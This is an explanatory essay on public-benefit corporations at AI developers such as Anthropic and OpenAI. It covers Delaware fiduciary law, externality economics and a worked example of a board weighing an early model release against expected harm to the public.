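# Public-benefit corporations in AI and the interests of a public that has no contract with them

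## How a corporation is governed and where the public stands

A public-benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are PBCs. Both also give people other than the usual investors power over their boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.

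Both companies adopted these devices partly out of concern for people who have no dealings with either company. Customers can stop buying and engineers can resign, but the general public has no similar way to respond to an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone who was not party to it. People fear large costs of this kind from AI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, mentions terrorism, disinformation and the pursuit of destructive goals by a superintelligent system.

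The easiest way to see what the PBC form changes and leaves alone is to compare it with the conventional corporation, a for-profit corporation with no public benefit in its charter.

### Who chooses the board

Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state. The charter sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries, and it binds everyone who buys shares later. Founders may file in any state, wherever their offices are, and American courts apply that state's law to the company's internal affairs. Delaware has long been the usual choice, and 64 percent of the Fortune 500 were incorporated there in 2013, according to Salon's *Delaware Gov. signs landmark social entrepreneurship law* (2013). OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but both are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statute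 and courts determine what their directors owe and to whom.

The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter gives the job of running a corporation to its board of directors, not its shareholders. The board hires and fires the executives and oversees the company's long-term plans. Shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause. As Rock (2023) points out in *Easterbrook and Fischel on Corporate Purpose*, shareholders are also by default the only participants who vote on mergers, on a sale of substantially all the assets and on changes to the charter, so workers, lenders and customers have no vote on these matters.

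Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* rules, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and many founders use the charter to give their own shares more votes. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. Outside investors hold 900 with one vote each, and the founder holds 100 with ten votes each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, about 53 percent, and can choose the whole board alone.

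A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, whom only the holders of that class can remove without cause. This separates control from financial interest more sharply than extra votes per share do, because the class may have almost no claim on profits. Anthropic's Trust holds its power through such a class.

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. The state's guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, explains that loyalty forbids directors to enrich themselves at the company's expense and requires them to act in good faith for its benefit. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, though a court will intervene only for gross negligence. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest and act with care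 and in good faith, the business judgment rule protects their decision, even if it turns out badly.

The duty of loyalty gives outsiders one protection. Directors may not cause the company to break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it complies with environmental, labor and criminal statutes. But fiduciary duty gives the board no separate reason to avoid harm that is lawful.

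Enforcement of these duties belongs to shareholders too, usually through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the corporation's behalf. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders* provisions, the plaintiff must have held stock at the time of the wrong (or have inherited it from someone who did). H2O's casebook entry *DGCL § 327* notes that the size of the holding does not matter in a conventional corporation. A customer, or a family living beside the company's plant, ordinarily lacks standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to sue over a breach of the directors' duties. They may be able to sue the company for an injury, but such a claim does not address the board's priorities.

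Rock reads Delaware law as making the benefit of shareholders the objective while leaving boards wide discretion over how to pursue it. In pursuing the company's economic value, directors may consider employees, the community, the environment and ethics, but they have no free-standing obligation to consider anyone but shareholders. In practice, a board can nearly always describe generosity as good for long-term value, and the business judgment rule will then protect it. Boards have less discretion when the company sells itself for cash, because Delaware's Supreme Court held in the *Revlon* case of 1986 that they must then seek the best price for shareholders. Thirty-two other states responded with statutes that clarified or rejected this narrow view of a board's duties, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025), an annual survey from New York University.

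A 2010 Delaware case, *eBay v. Newmark*, shows the limit of directors' discretion. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran the classified-advertising site Craigslist largely as a public service. eBay owned 28.4 percent of it, and the two men owned the rest. When eBay started a competing service, they adopted a plan restricting eBay's ability to sell its shares to a third party. Their stated reason was that their heirs might one day sell to eBay, which would then abandon the public-service mission for revenue. Rock observes that they could have defended the plan as protecting the business from a competitor, but seem to have refused. Chancellor William Chandler said he admired their wish to serve communities, but he blocked the plan because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, and so had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

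This is shareholder primacy, the rule or practice of running a company for its shareholders' financial benefit. The case is weaker evidence for a strict rule than its language suggests, since the directors lost largely because they would not offer a business reason. But a company whose purpose may openly and repeatedly conflict with profit has reason not to rely on its directors to find such a reason every time.

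The Grunin Center also describes a more recent decision, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), which bears more directly on outsiders. A Meta shareholder argued that most investors own stock in many companies, so any damage Meta did to the wider economy would cause them losses elsewhere. The court kept to the default rule that directors owe their duties to shareholders as holders of stock in that particular company. Even a shareholder, then, has no claim on the board for harm the company does to her other interests.

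### The firm as a web of contracts

The best-known defense of this arrangement starts from the idea that a company has no interests of its own. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described the corporation as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. Workers, suppliers, lenders, shareholders and customers each have an agreement with it, and these contractual relations "are the essence of the firm." Jensen and Meckling thought it seriously misleading to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility, because the question treats the firm as a person. In their account, a firm's behavior resembles a market's because it results from many people's conflicting aims.

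Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two law professors at the University of Chicago, built a theory of corporate law on this foundation in the 1980s and in a 1991 book. They argued for shareholder control roughly on the grounds that most parties who contract with a company bargain for fixed payments such as wages, interest and pensions, while shareholders get whatever is left. If a company takes in $100 million and owes $90 million to others, its shareholders get $10 million. If revenue falls by five percent and the fixed payments don't change, the shareholders lose half of that $10 million. If revenue rises by five percent, they keep the whole increase.

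Because shareholders receive what is left after everyone else is paid, they have the strongest reason to care whether the next decision is a good one. They are also the most exposed, because nobody can write a detailed contract for that remainder. Hayden and Bodie, summarizing the book, add that shareholders have a common preference for wealth, which makes them well suited to governing by vote. The other parties agree to leave them the votes and protect themselves through their own contracts.

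Asked what the goal of a corporation should be, Easterbrook and Fischel replied, "Who cares?" They thought a newspaper could put publishing first and profit second, and a bank could prefer to lend to minority-owned businesses, so long as investors knew this when they bought in. They objected to a company raising money on the ordinary promise of profit and then dropping that promise. The PBC did not yet exist when they wrote, but it fits their view well because it is one more set of terms that investors can accept or refuse. Rock suggests thinking of the benefit corporation as a standard-form contract.

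In *Corporate law and Residual Claimants*, Black argues that shareholders are not the only ones who bear the remainder. Employees, creditors, suppliers and customers often gain substantially when a firm does well and suffer when it does badly, and so does the government, through taxes. An engineer paid mostly in stock, or a supplier with one large customer, has more at stake than a fixed payment. This is a good objection to the usual explanation of why only shareholders vote, and it might support giving votes to workers or lenders.

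It does little for non-contracting parties, those whom the company affects without any agreement, above all the general public. Black's longer list still consists of claimants on the firm's income. The public appears on it only through the tax authorities, whose share grows with the company's profits even when earning them harms its neighbors. When Easterbrook and Fischel ask who cares, they treat outsiders as "strangers to the bargain" whose doubts about an unusual venture are no ground for objecting to it. That is reasonable when outsiders merely expect the venture to fail, but much less so when they will bear some of the harm it causes.

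The theory is consistent with companies imposing costs on outsiders. Jensen and Meckling note that statutes limit the contracts people may make, and the natural reading is that those statutes, rather than the board, should protect outsiders. The defense of shareholder control therefore assumes that other laws provide this protection. Where regulation lags behind a technology, people who have no contract with the company have neither a vote in it nor a law that protects them.

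### The public-benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. Under this balancing duty, directors must consider the interests of the general public, because the people materially affected are the company's stakeholders whether or not they have a contract with it. The rest of Delaware's corporate law, including the rules on who elects the board, still applies except where the subchapter adds or changes a requirement.

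The form began with B Lab, a nonprofit that wanted to let entrepreneurs opt out of shareholder primacy. B Lab and a corporate lawyer, William H. Clark Jr., drafted the first bill, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maryland's Benefit Corporation*. Maryland's governor signed it on April 13, 2010, and it took effect that October. Delaware became the nineteenth state with such a law in July 2013, according to Foley Hoag's *Delaware Enacts Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013). The Grunin Center now counts such laws in 41 states and the District of Columbia. Most states call the form a "benefit corporation", while Delaware calls its version a "public-benefit corporation".

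Founders may need the public-benefit corporation (PBC) form because an ordinary charter clause may not be enough to displace directors' duty to shareholders. Rock once believed such a clause would be enough but has come to doubt it. Delaware's courts strike down charter terms that conflict with settled public policy, and this one may well do so. The PBC statute strengthens the case against such a clause, because the legislature has now laid down how a company opts out of the duty. Since 2020, converting to or from a PBC has generally required only an ordinary majority of the shares, instead of the supermajority once needed.

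The legal form is different from the "B Corp" label on packaging, though people often confuse the two. B Lab certifies companies as B Corps after assessing their social and environmental performance against its own standards. Corporations, cooperatives and limited liability companies can all earn the certificate. Benefit corporation is a legal status under state law, and B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* states that this status comes with no set performance standard. Some B Corps become benefit corporations to satisfy one of the certificate's requirements, but a company can have either without the other. An outsider can therefore tell from a company's PBC status what its directors must weigh, but not how well the company behaves.

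Among the leading AI companies in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public-benefit corporations (PBCs). Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a subsidiary with capped profits in 2019, before it adopted the PBC form. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) traces this earlier history. Alphabet, which owns Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, is a conventional corporation, and so are Meta and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI began as a PBC and gave up the status.

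Rock argues that the original promise of profit no longer protects shareholders much, since a majority vote can now turn a conventional corporation into a PBC. Companies still generally pursue profit because they need to raise capital and because shareholders can remove directors who neglect the share price. He concludes that shareholders are protected mainly by their governance rights rather than their contract. If that is true of investors, a duty to consider the public may be worth little when the public can neither vote nor sue. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation are attempts to back that duty with votes. It is unclear whether such arrangements can make a board protect people who have no contract with the company when doing so hurts those who have one, and how much outside law must do instead.

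## Why the general public cannot bargain with a company

When Anthropic announced its Trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary corporate governance would not be enough for an AI company. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate prices and terms that reflect the costs and benefits of the exchange to them. The general public has no contract with the company, so it lacks "a means to charge or pay" for the costs and benefits it experiences. Directors answer to shareholders and often receive stock as part of their pay, so nobody with power over the board has a financial reason to bring up the public's losses.

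Anthropic concluded that the larger a company's externalities are, the less well the usual arrangements serve people who have no contract with it. It expected AI's externalities to be exceptionally large, possibly including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as great benefits to health and safety. It also thought laws and social norms had not yet adapted to them.

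This claim concerns a small number of decisions. Anthropic said that most of its daily choices involve no conflict between profit and the public interest, because commercial success pays for safety research on advanced models. It was worried about extreme events, and whether a company's leaders would check a new model for catastrophic risks when they could instead be first to market.

The argument that the general public cannot bargain with a company is much older than Anthropic, and economists have spent a century working out when it holds. It does not depend on Anthropic's word, which is weak evidence because a company that is raising money has reason to present itself as responsible.

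### Pigou, Coase and the cost of a bargain

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou described cases in which a paid service between two people also helps or harms third parties, with no practical way to collect payment for the help or compensation for the harm. Factory smoke dirtied laundry, damaged buildings and made people spend more on artificial light, and the factory paid for none of it. A landowner who kept game let his rabbits overrun the neighbor's fields. Investors consider their own return rather than society's, so they put too much money into activities that harm third parties and too little into those that help them.

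Pigou saw why better contracts would not protect people harmed by a business they have no contract with. A tenant farmer near the end of his lease has little reason to improve the land, but the landlord can fix that by promising to compensate him for improvements. Factory smoke, by contrast, harms people who are not party to any contract that the factory and its customers could amend. Pigou thought the state could correct the problem, most obviously with taxes and subsidies.

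Pigou counted only some losses to outsiders as costs of this kind. When a better method of production lowers prices, the owners of the old machines lose income, but their former customers save the same amount. This distinction applies to the economic disruption that Anthropic mentions. If AI makes translation cheap, a translation agency loses fees and its clients keep the money. The agency's owners may deserve sympathy, but on Pigou's reasoning society as a whole has not lost those fees. By the same reasoning, the months a translator spends out of work are a loss to society, because nobody gains from them.

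Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to the tradition Pigou had started because it overlooked that harm is reciprocal. Protecting the neighbors from smoke harms the factory, so the question is which harm to allow. He then asked what would happen if people could bargain at no cost, using the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighboring farm. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The herd therefore ends up the same size under either rule, and the law determines only who pays whom.

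Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. According to *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?* (2024), a history of the theorem, it holds only under restrictive assumptions, in particular that transaction costs are zero. Coase called this assumption "very unrealistic". People who want a bargain have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. They will do so only if they expect to gain more than these steps cost. Coase expected the costs to be high when many people are involved, as is usually the case with smoke, and he accepted that government regulation might then do better. He also warned that regulators make mistakes and that doing nothing is sometimes the least costly option.

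Hovenkamp, in *The Coase Theorem and Arthur Cecil Pigou*, argues that Pigou had already worked out much of Coase's analysis, including the role of transaction costs, and that Coase trusted bargaining too much even between two parties. The dispute matters less for the general public, because neither economist expected a factory to bargain with a whole city.

### A release decision

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company can release a new model now or spend three months on safety work first. Releasing now earns the company an extra $400 million. It also adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to people outside the company, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. The company expects to pay $50 million of that in damages.

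| Effect of releasing now | Amount |
|---|---|
| Company's extra earnings | +$400m |
| Damages the company expects to pay | −$50m |
| Company's net gain | +$350m |
| Outsiders' expected loss after damages | −$950m |
| Overall effect | −$600m |

If bargaining were free, the company would delay the release. Outsiders would pay up to $950 million for the delay, and the company would accept anything above $350 million. At a price of $600 million, the company would be $250 million better off than if it had released the model immediately, and outsiders would be $350 million better off.

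But the outsiders are 300 million people who each lose about $3. The delay is worth $600 million overall, or $2 per person. The bargain therefore makes sense only if someone can contact each person, agree on terms, collect the money and monitor the company for less than $2 a head, which seems unlikely.

Even if a cheap app could do all of this, each person would do better by letting the others pay. Any delay to the release would apply to everyone, including people who did not contribute, and one person's $2 will almost never decide whether the fund reaches its target. If enough people free ride like this, the fund fails, although all of them would have gained from its success.

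Most people would not know there was anything to bargain over. Much of the evidence about a model's dangers comes from the company's own tests, and someone with an expected loss of $3 would be foolish to spend a day studying them. The expected loss is this small only because an accident is improbable. If one happens, the average loss is about $333, and some people may die.

Some of the harm may fall on people not yet born, who cannot negotiate. A government can act on their behalf, but the protection then comes from public policy rather than a bargain.

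Paying might also be unwise. A company that receives $600 million for waiting has a reason to prepare another dangerous release, or to say that it has one. Coase noticed that the rancher in his example might enlarge the herd to get a larger payment, though he dismissed this as a preliminary to the agreement. The public would also have to pay every other developer able to build a similar model, because some of the harm would occur anyway if a competitor did what the cautious company declined to do. That share of the harm is called the replacement effect.

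Giving the public a stronger legal right would not make bargaining work either. If the law let every person veto a release, the company would need permission from 300 million people. That would stop the release in the example, but it would also stop one that earned $400 million and did $10 million of harm, because anyone could hold out for a larger payment. When bargaining is this difficult, the result largely depends on who holds the legal right at the start, as Coase argued.

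The example suggests that Anthropic's claim that ordinary governance serves the public less well as externalities grow needs correcting. A large harm to a few identifiable neighbors may well end in a lawsuit or a settlement. The public is in the worst position when the total harm is large, each person's expected share is small, and the company expects to pay for little of it.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

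The same problem makes companies do too little work that helps outsiders. Suppose an AI company could spend $30 million on research into detecting when models deceive their users. The research would add $20 million to the value of its own products. If the company published it, other developers and the public would gain another $200 million. Society would gain $190 million overall, but the company would lose $10 million, so a board that counts only profit would not fund the work. The beneficiaries could cover the $10 million, but each would prefer that someone else pay.

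Pigou considered scientific research the most important example of an unpaid benefit. Inventors often cannot patent their improvements or keep them secret, so the reward soon passes to the public through lower prices. Patents let some inventors keep more of the reward, but they are an awkward solution for safety research because a developer that charged for a safety technique would discourage its competitors from using it.

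Unpaid benefits also complicate the release decision. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) stress in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that AI has large externalities in both directions, since it may raise productivity and speed up innovation as well as cause harm. Suppose that having the model three months earlier would bring outsiders $700 million of benefits they do not pay for. Their expected loss falls from $950 million to $250 million, while the company still gains $350 million. Releasing now is then better by $100 million overall, and a board that counted only the harm would wrongly delay the release. A board that wants to serve the public has to estimate both the harm and the benefits, and it will often have poor evidence for either.

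### Damages for very large harms

Courts can make a company take account of the harm it causes by making it pay damages. In the example, the company expects to pay for only a twentieth of the harm. One reason this can happen is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Victims can claim the company's assets, but not its shareholders' houses and savings.

Suppose the company has $5 billion in assets. It cannot pay more than that for a $100 billion accident, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of the accident gives it an expected loss of $50 million, the figure used in the example. This assumes that a court would certainly hold the company liable. The company would prefer to wait only if its expected damages exceeded $400 million, which would require it to have more than $40 billion in assets.

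*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives a general model of how much care a company takes when it could cause losses larger than its assets. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that care, *L* the loss if one occurs, and *y* the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But when *y* is smaller than *L*, a risk-neutral company that is liable for every accident it causes will minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. It takes care as if an accident could cost no more than its own assets, and if those are small enough, it takes no care at all. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on its safety.

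The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. Because proper care frees the company from liability, even a company with limited assets may find it worthwhile. But this works only if a court can determine what proper care was, which is difficult for a technology as new as advanced AI. A careful company also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may go ahead with a project whose remaining risk is too high.

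Companies also have less reason to insure against such losses. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability coverage spends 70% of the premium on losses that victims would otherwise have borne.

An article in Lawfare treats this as one of three main reasons why leading AI developers underinvest in safety. The Institute for Law & AI describes possible harms so large that no court could, in practice, enforce a compensation award. The biggest developers have far more than $5 billion, so the prospect of damages should influence them more than it does the company in the example. But no company could pay for many trillions of dollars of harm, and nobody would be left to sue if an accident killed everyone.

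### Customers, staff and reputation

People who have contracts with a company may care about those who do not. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that many consumers buy electric cars or fair-trade coffee partly for the sake of others. Engineers can refuse to work on a project they consider dangerous. The public might therefore be protected indirectly by market discipline, which is the pressure that prices, lost customers, costlier capital and departing staff put on a company.

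The threat of losing customers restrains a company to some extent, but customers face the same difficulty as the public. Someone who leaves for a safer but less capable model gives up all the advantages of the more capable one, and has almost no effect on the chance of an accident unless many others leave too. If the company in the example earns $70 from each customer, it would have to lose five million of them before the early release stopped being profitable.

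Employees have more influence than the general public, because there are fewer of them and the best are hard to replace. But many employees at the leading AI companies own shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls staff and business partners with large stakes in a company's future profits "superstakeholders", and argues that they push the company toward profit. An engineer whose shares will rise after an early release may still object to the release, but the public would be unwise to count on that.

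Contracting parties cannot always protect themselves, let alone anyone else. Anthropic assumed that customers can demand terms that reflect the full costs of a transaction, but customers can do this only if they know those costs. A patient who cannot tell good medical advice from bad has no reason to pay more for a model that gives better advice, so its developer will struggle to recover the cost of making it more accurate.

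The complaint in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware case about the harm Meta does to the wider economy, cited press reports that Meta's internal research had found Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) summarized the complaint's allegations, which he had to assume were true at that stage. The girls did not have this research, even though they were Instagram's own users.

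Laster thought that concern for reputation gives directors some reason to avoid harming the public. If they turn their company into "a pariah", he wrote, it will not create lasting value for its shareholders. This concern protects the public best when people can see the harm, trace it to the company and react before it is too late. Much of what the complaint alleged about Meta became public only after a whistleblower disclosed internal documents, and Meta made $39.3 billion in profit that year.

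Martin Shkreli ran the drug company Turing when it raised the price of the medicine Daraprim fifty-fold. He said that he had a duty to maximize shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales reply that he could have justified a lower price by pointing to the damage to Turing's reputation, which did turn out to be disastrous. But the risk of that damage did not stop Turing from raising the price. In a catastrophe, the loss of reputation is also limited in much the same way as legal damages, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

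### Shareholders who care about more than money

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should generally make as much money as possible for a company's owners while obeying the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales agree that directors should serve shareholders, but they think shareholders want more than money. They suggest that someone who would spend $100 to reduce pollution damage by $120 would also want a company she owns shares in to do so.

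Friedman's position works well for charity, because a shareholder can give away her dividend as easily as the company can give away its profit, but it works badly when the same act produces both the profit and the harm. Hart and Zingales mention Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines like those used in mass killings. Ending the sales may well prevent more deaths than shareholders could by spending the profits on gun control. Releasing a dangerous AI model is similar, because no shareholder can use her dividend to undo the release.

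In their model, a shareholder gives harm to strangers a weight between zero and one, but only when she feels responsible for the decision. She votes for the cleaner option if her weight times the harm it avoids exceeds the profit it gives up. In their example, a company can make $150 and cause $60 of pollution, or make $100 and cause none. She votes for the cleaner option if her weight is above 50/60, or five-sixths. In the release example, she would vote to wait if she counted a dollar of harm to strangers as more than about 37 cents of lost profit (350/950).

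That standard does not seem impossible to meet. *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by Hart and Zingales, describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including some demands that may lower a company's market value.

But shareholders may never get to vote. Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way a takeover market can push companies toward profit even when most shareholders would prefer restraint. In their example, the company is worth $100 if investors expect it to choose the cleaner option. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for any shares he can get, and announces that if he wins a majority he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. A small shareholder knows her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, selling gets her $120 instead of $110. If it fails, she has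 sold for $120 and can buy back in at $100. So she sells, even if she would have voted against the takeover. The bidder then switches to the polluting option, which makes the company worth $150, and gains $30.

Nobody has a similar financial incentive to buy a polluting company and clean it up. A public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 after the cleanup.

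Hart and Zingales concede that this kind of takeover has largely disappeared in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it difficult to offer a much lower second price, and the defenses known as poison pills effectively force a bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because boards and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a legal duty to maximize market value. As ProMarket notes, the drift also depends on shareholders judging an act only by its consequences. A shareholder who followed Kant, and acted only as she could will everyone to act, would have reason to refuse the $120.

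Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on company policy. This could help the public, but shareholders would need to know about the harm, and at some companies their votes would make no difference. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has majority control with 13.6 percent of the equity. Even where votes count, the public would have no say and would depend on the generosity of shareholders it did not choose. If the typical shareholder in the AI company gave strangers' interests a weight of 0.2, the company would release the model.

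A founder could instead write a social mission into the charter. Because courts defer so much to boards, Hart and Zingales doubted that courts would enforce such a mission, so they wondered whether benefit corporations would succeed.

### Shareholders who own the rest of the economy

James McRitchie, the shareholder who sued Meta's directors, based his argument on investors' losses elsewhere in their portfolios, so it does not depend on anyone's generosity. Broadly diversified institutions held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares.

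Suppose the AI company's investors in the release example also own every other company. They gain $350 million from the early release. If more than $350 million of the outsiders' $950 million loss falls on their other companies, they are worse off overall and should want the AI company to wait. McRitchie argued that Meta's directors therefore had a duty to manage the company for the benefit of diversified investors, which would mean considering the economy as a whole.

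Laster dismissed the case under the default rule that ties directors' duties to their own company. He considered the rule so basic that no Delaware court had needed to state it, and he could not depart from the state Supreme Court decisions that assume it. Boards still have some room to consider the interests of diversified investors if they choose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) distinguishes this freedom from a duty to serve those investors, which Delaware law does not impose. Laster added that a company could write such a duty into its charter.

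Even with such a duty, directors would serve investors rather than the public. Laster cited two law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor who owns all the companies in an industry gains if they produce less and charge more, although their customers lose. Harm to people also affects an investor's portfolio only when it changes the value of companies, so the illness of someone who owns no stock and buys very little has hardly any effect on it.

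Laster called externalities "a serious concern", but he thought state corporate law "a poor vehicle" for dealing with them. If Delaware tried to regulate them through directors' duties, companies that objected could incorporate in another state. Laster relied partly on Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who argued in 2015 that reviving regulation would protect workers, consumers and the environment more effectively than changing corporate law. As Laster acknowledged, Strine has since become more sympathetic to the reformers. By 2021 Strine thought companies had used their power to make regulation less effective, and he called for wider use of public-benefit corporations.

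## What the public-benefit statute asks of directors

Strine's call for wider use of public-benefit corporations (PBCs) assumes that their directors must do something other directors need not. Delaware's PBC rules are in eight short sections of its General Corporation Law, 361 to 368. The legislature changed the sections on balancing and conversion in 2020. Its latest amendments to the corporate law, in force since August 2026, do not change them, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

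### The purpose and the three interests

Under the Delaware Code, a PBC is meant to produce at least one specific benefit named in its charter and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner." A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on at least one category of people, entities, communities or interests other than the shareholders. The effect may be, for example, artistic, economic, environmental, medical, religious or technological.

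A poetry publisher could meet this definition, and so could a company that promises only to make its own product less harmful. The beneficiaries need not be the general public. A software company could probably choose better tools for dentists as its public benefit, even if dentists are its customers.

The public gets more from the balancing duty in section 365. The board must weigh the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, along with the shareholders' returns and the named benefit. If the dentists' software leaks patients' records, the board must weigh the patients' interests even though the charter does not mention them.

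The statute does not define "balance", rank the three interests, or set a minimum for any of them. It also provides no way to compare a lower chance of an accident with a higher profit.

Section 365 also limits what anyone can demand of the directors. They owe no duty to an outsider on account of her interest in the named benefit or the harm the company does to her. They satisfy their fiduciary duties to the shareholders and the corporation if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Only the last of these conditions concerns the decision itself rather than how the board reaches it, and it rules out very few decisions.

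Owning the company's shares does not by itself stop a director from counting as "disinterested" in a balancing decision, unless it would create a conflict of interest in a conventional corporation. In the release example, the AI company gains $350 million by releasing a model immediately, while outsiders lose an expected $950 million. A director who owns 2 percent of the company gains about $7 million from the early release, but she can vote for it and still count as disinterested. Nearly every founder would have a conflict without this rule, but it means that the people who weigh the public's losses against profit may own a good part of that profit.

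The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, the 2020 law that added this rule, also reduced directors' personal risk. Delaware lets a charter free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Before 2020, a PBC could add a charter clause so that directors with no conflict of interest would not be treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith if they failed to balance interests as the statute requires. That protection now applies automatically unless the PBC opts out in its charter.

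### How much weight the public gets

The release example shows how much the statute leaves to the board. Let *w* be the weight directors give to a dollar of outsiders' losses, compared with a dollar for shareholders. Like the shareholder in Hart and Zingales's model, the board should wait if 950*w* is greater than 350, that is, if *w* is above about 0.37.

A board with a *w* of 0.5 values the outsiders' loss at $475 million and waits, while a board with a *w* of 0.2 values it at $190 million and releases the model. If both boards studied the evidence and had no conflict of interest, both decisions can be lawful, because the statute does not set *w*.

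A board that gave outsiders no weight would breach its duty to balance interests, but this would be hard to prove unless the directors had put it in writing. If a board heard an hour's presentation on the risks and then released the model, an outside observer could hardly tell whether its *w* was 0.2 or zero.

The board also has to estimate the risk. The example put the chance of an accident at 1 percent. If everything else stays the same, other estimates change the weight at which waiting becomes the better choice:

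| Estimated chance of an accident | Company's net gain from releasing now | Outsiders' net loss | Board waits if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $385m | $285m | 1.35 |
| 0.5% | $375m | $475m | 0.79 |
| 1% | $350m | $950m | 0.37 |
| 2% | $300m | $1,900m | 0.16 |

A board that wants to release the model can therefore do so without admitting that it cares little about the public. With a *w* of 0.5, it would wait if it believed the risk was 1 percent and release if it believed the risk was 0.5 percent, and nobody can measure the risk of a new model that precisely. At 0.3 percent, even a board that valued strangers as highly as its own shareholders would release it.

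The benefit named in the charter may not settle the matter either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, restates the charter's purpose. One director could argue that "responsible development" means waiting. Another could reply that a model that speeds up medical research would better serve "the long-term benefit of humanity" if it arrived three months sooner.

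### The model legislation

Most other states based their laws on B Lab's template, the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation. B Lab lobbied and negotiated in Delaware for eighteen months (Murray 2014, *Social Enterprise Innovation*), but the state wrote its own version. The Maine Legislature's 2019 bill, *An Act Concerning the Establishment of Benefit Corporations*, follows the model closely and shows how its provisions read as law.

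| | Delaware | Model legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific public benefit | A general public benefit, with specific ones optional |
| Directors' task | Balance three interests | Consider seven interests and factors |
| Independent standard for measuring the benefit | Optional | Required |
| Vote to enter or leave the form | Majority of the voting shares, unless the charter requires more | Two-thirds |
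| Directors' duty to outside beneficiaries | None | None |

The model statute defines a general public benefit as a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. A company could not satisfy this definition just by making better tools for dentists. But Joo (2025) argues in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* that a purpose this broad could include almost anything and is therefore impossible to violate. The difference from Delaware law may also be small in practice, because some Delaware PBCs have copied the general benefit into their charters as their specific one, according to Penn State's *Benefit Corporations*.

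Directors must consider seven factors: the shareholders, the workforce (including suppliers' workers), the customers, the community, the environment, the company's own short-term and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public benefit. Penn State calls "consider" a weaker requirement than Delaware's "balance". A board can consider the neighbors' interests and then disregard them, whereas balancing implies that they must sometimes affect the result. The stronger verb probably adds little, since Delaware's courts would accept almost any informed and disinterested balance.

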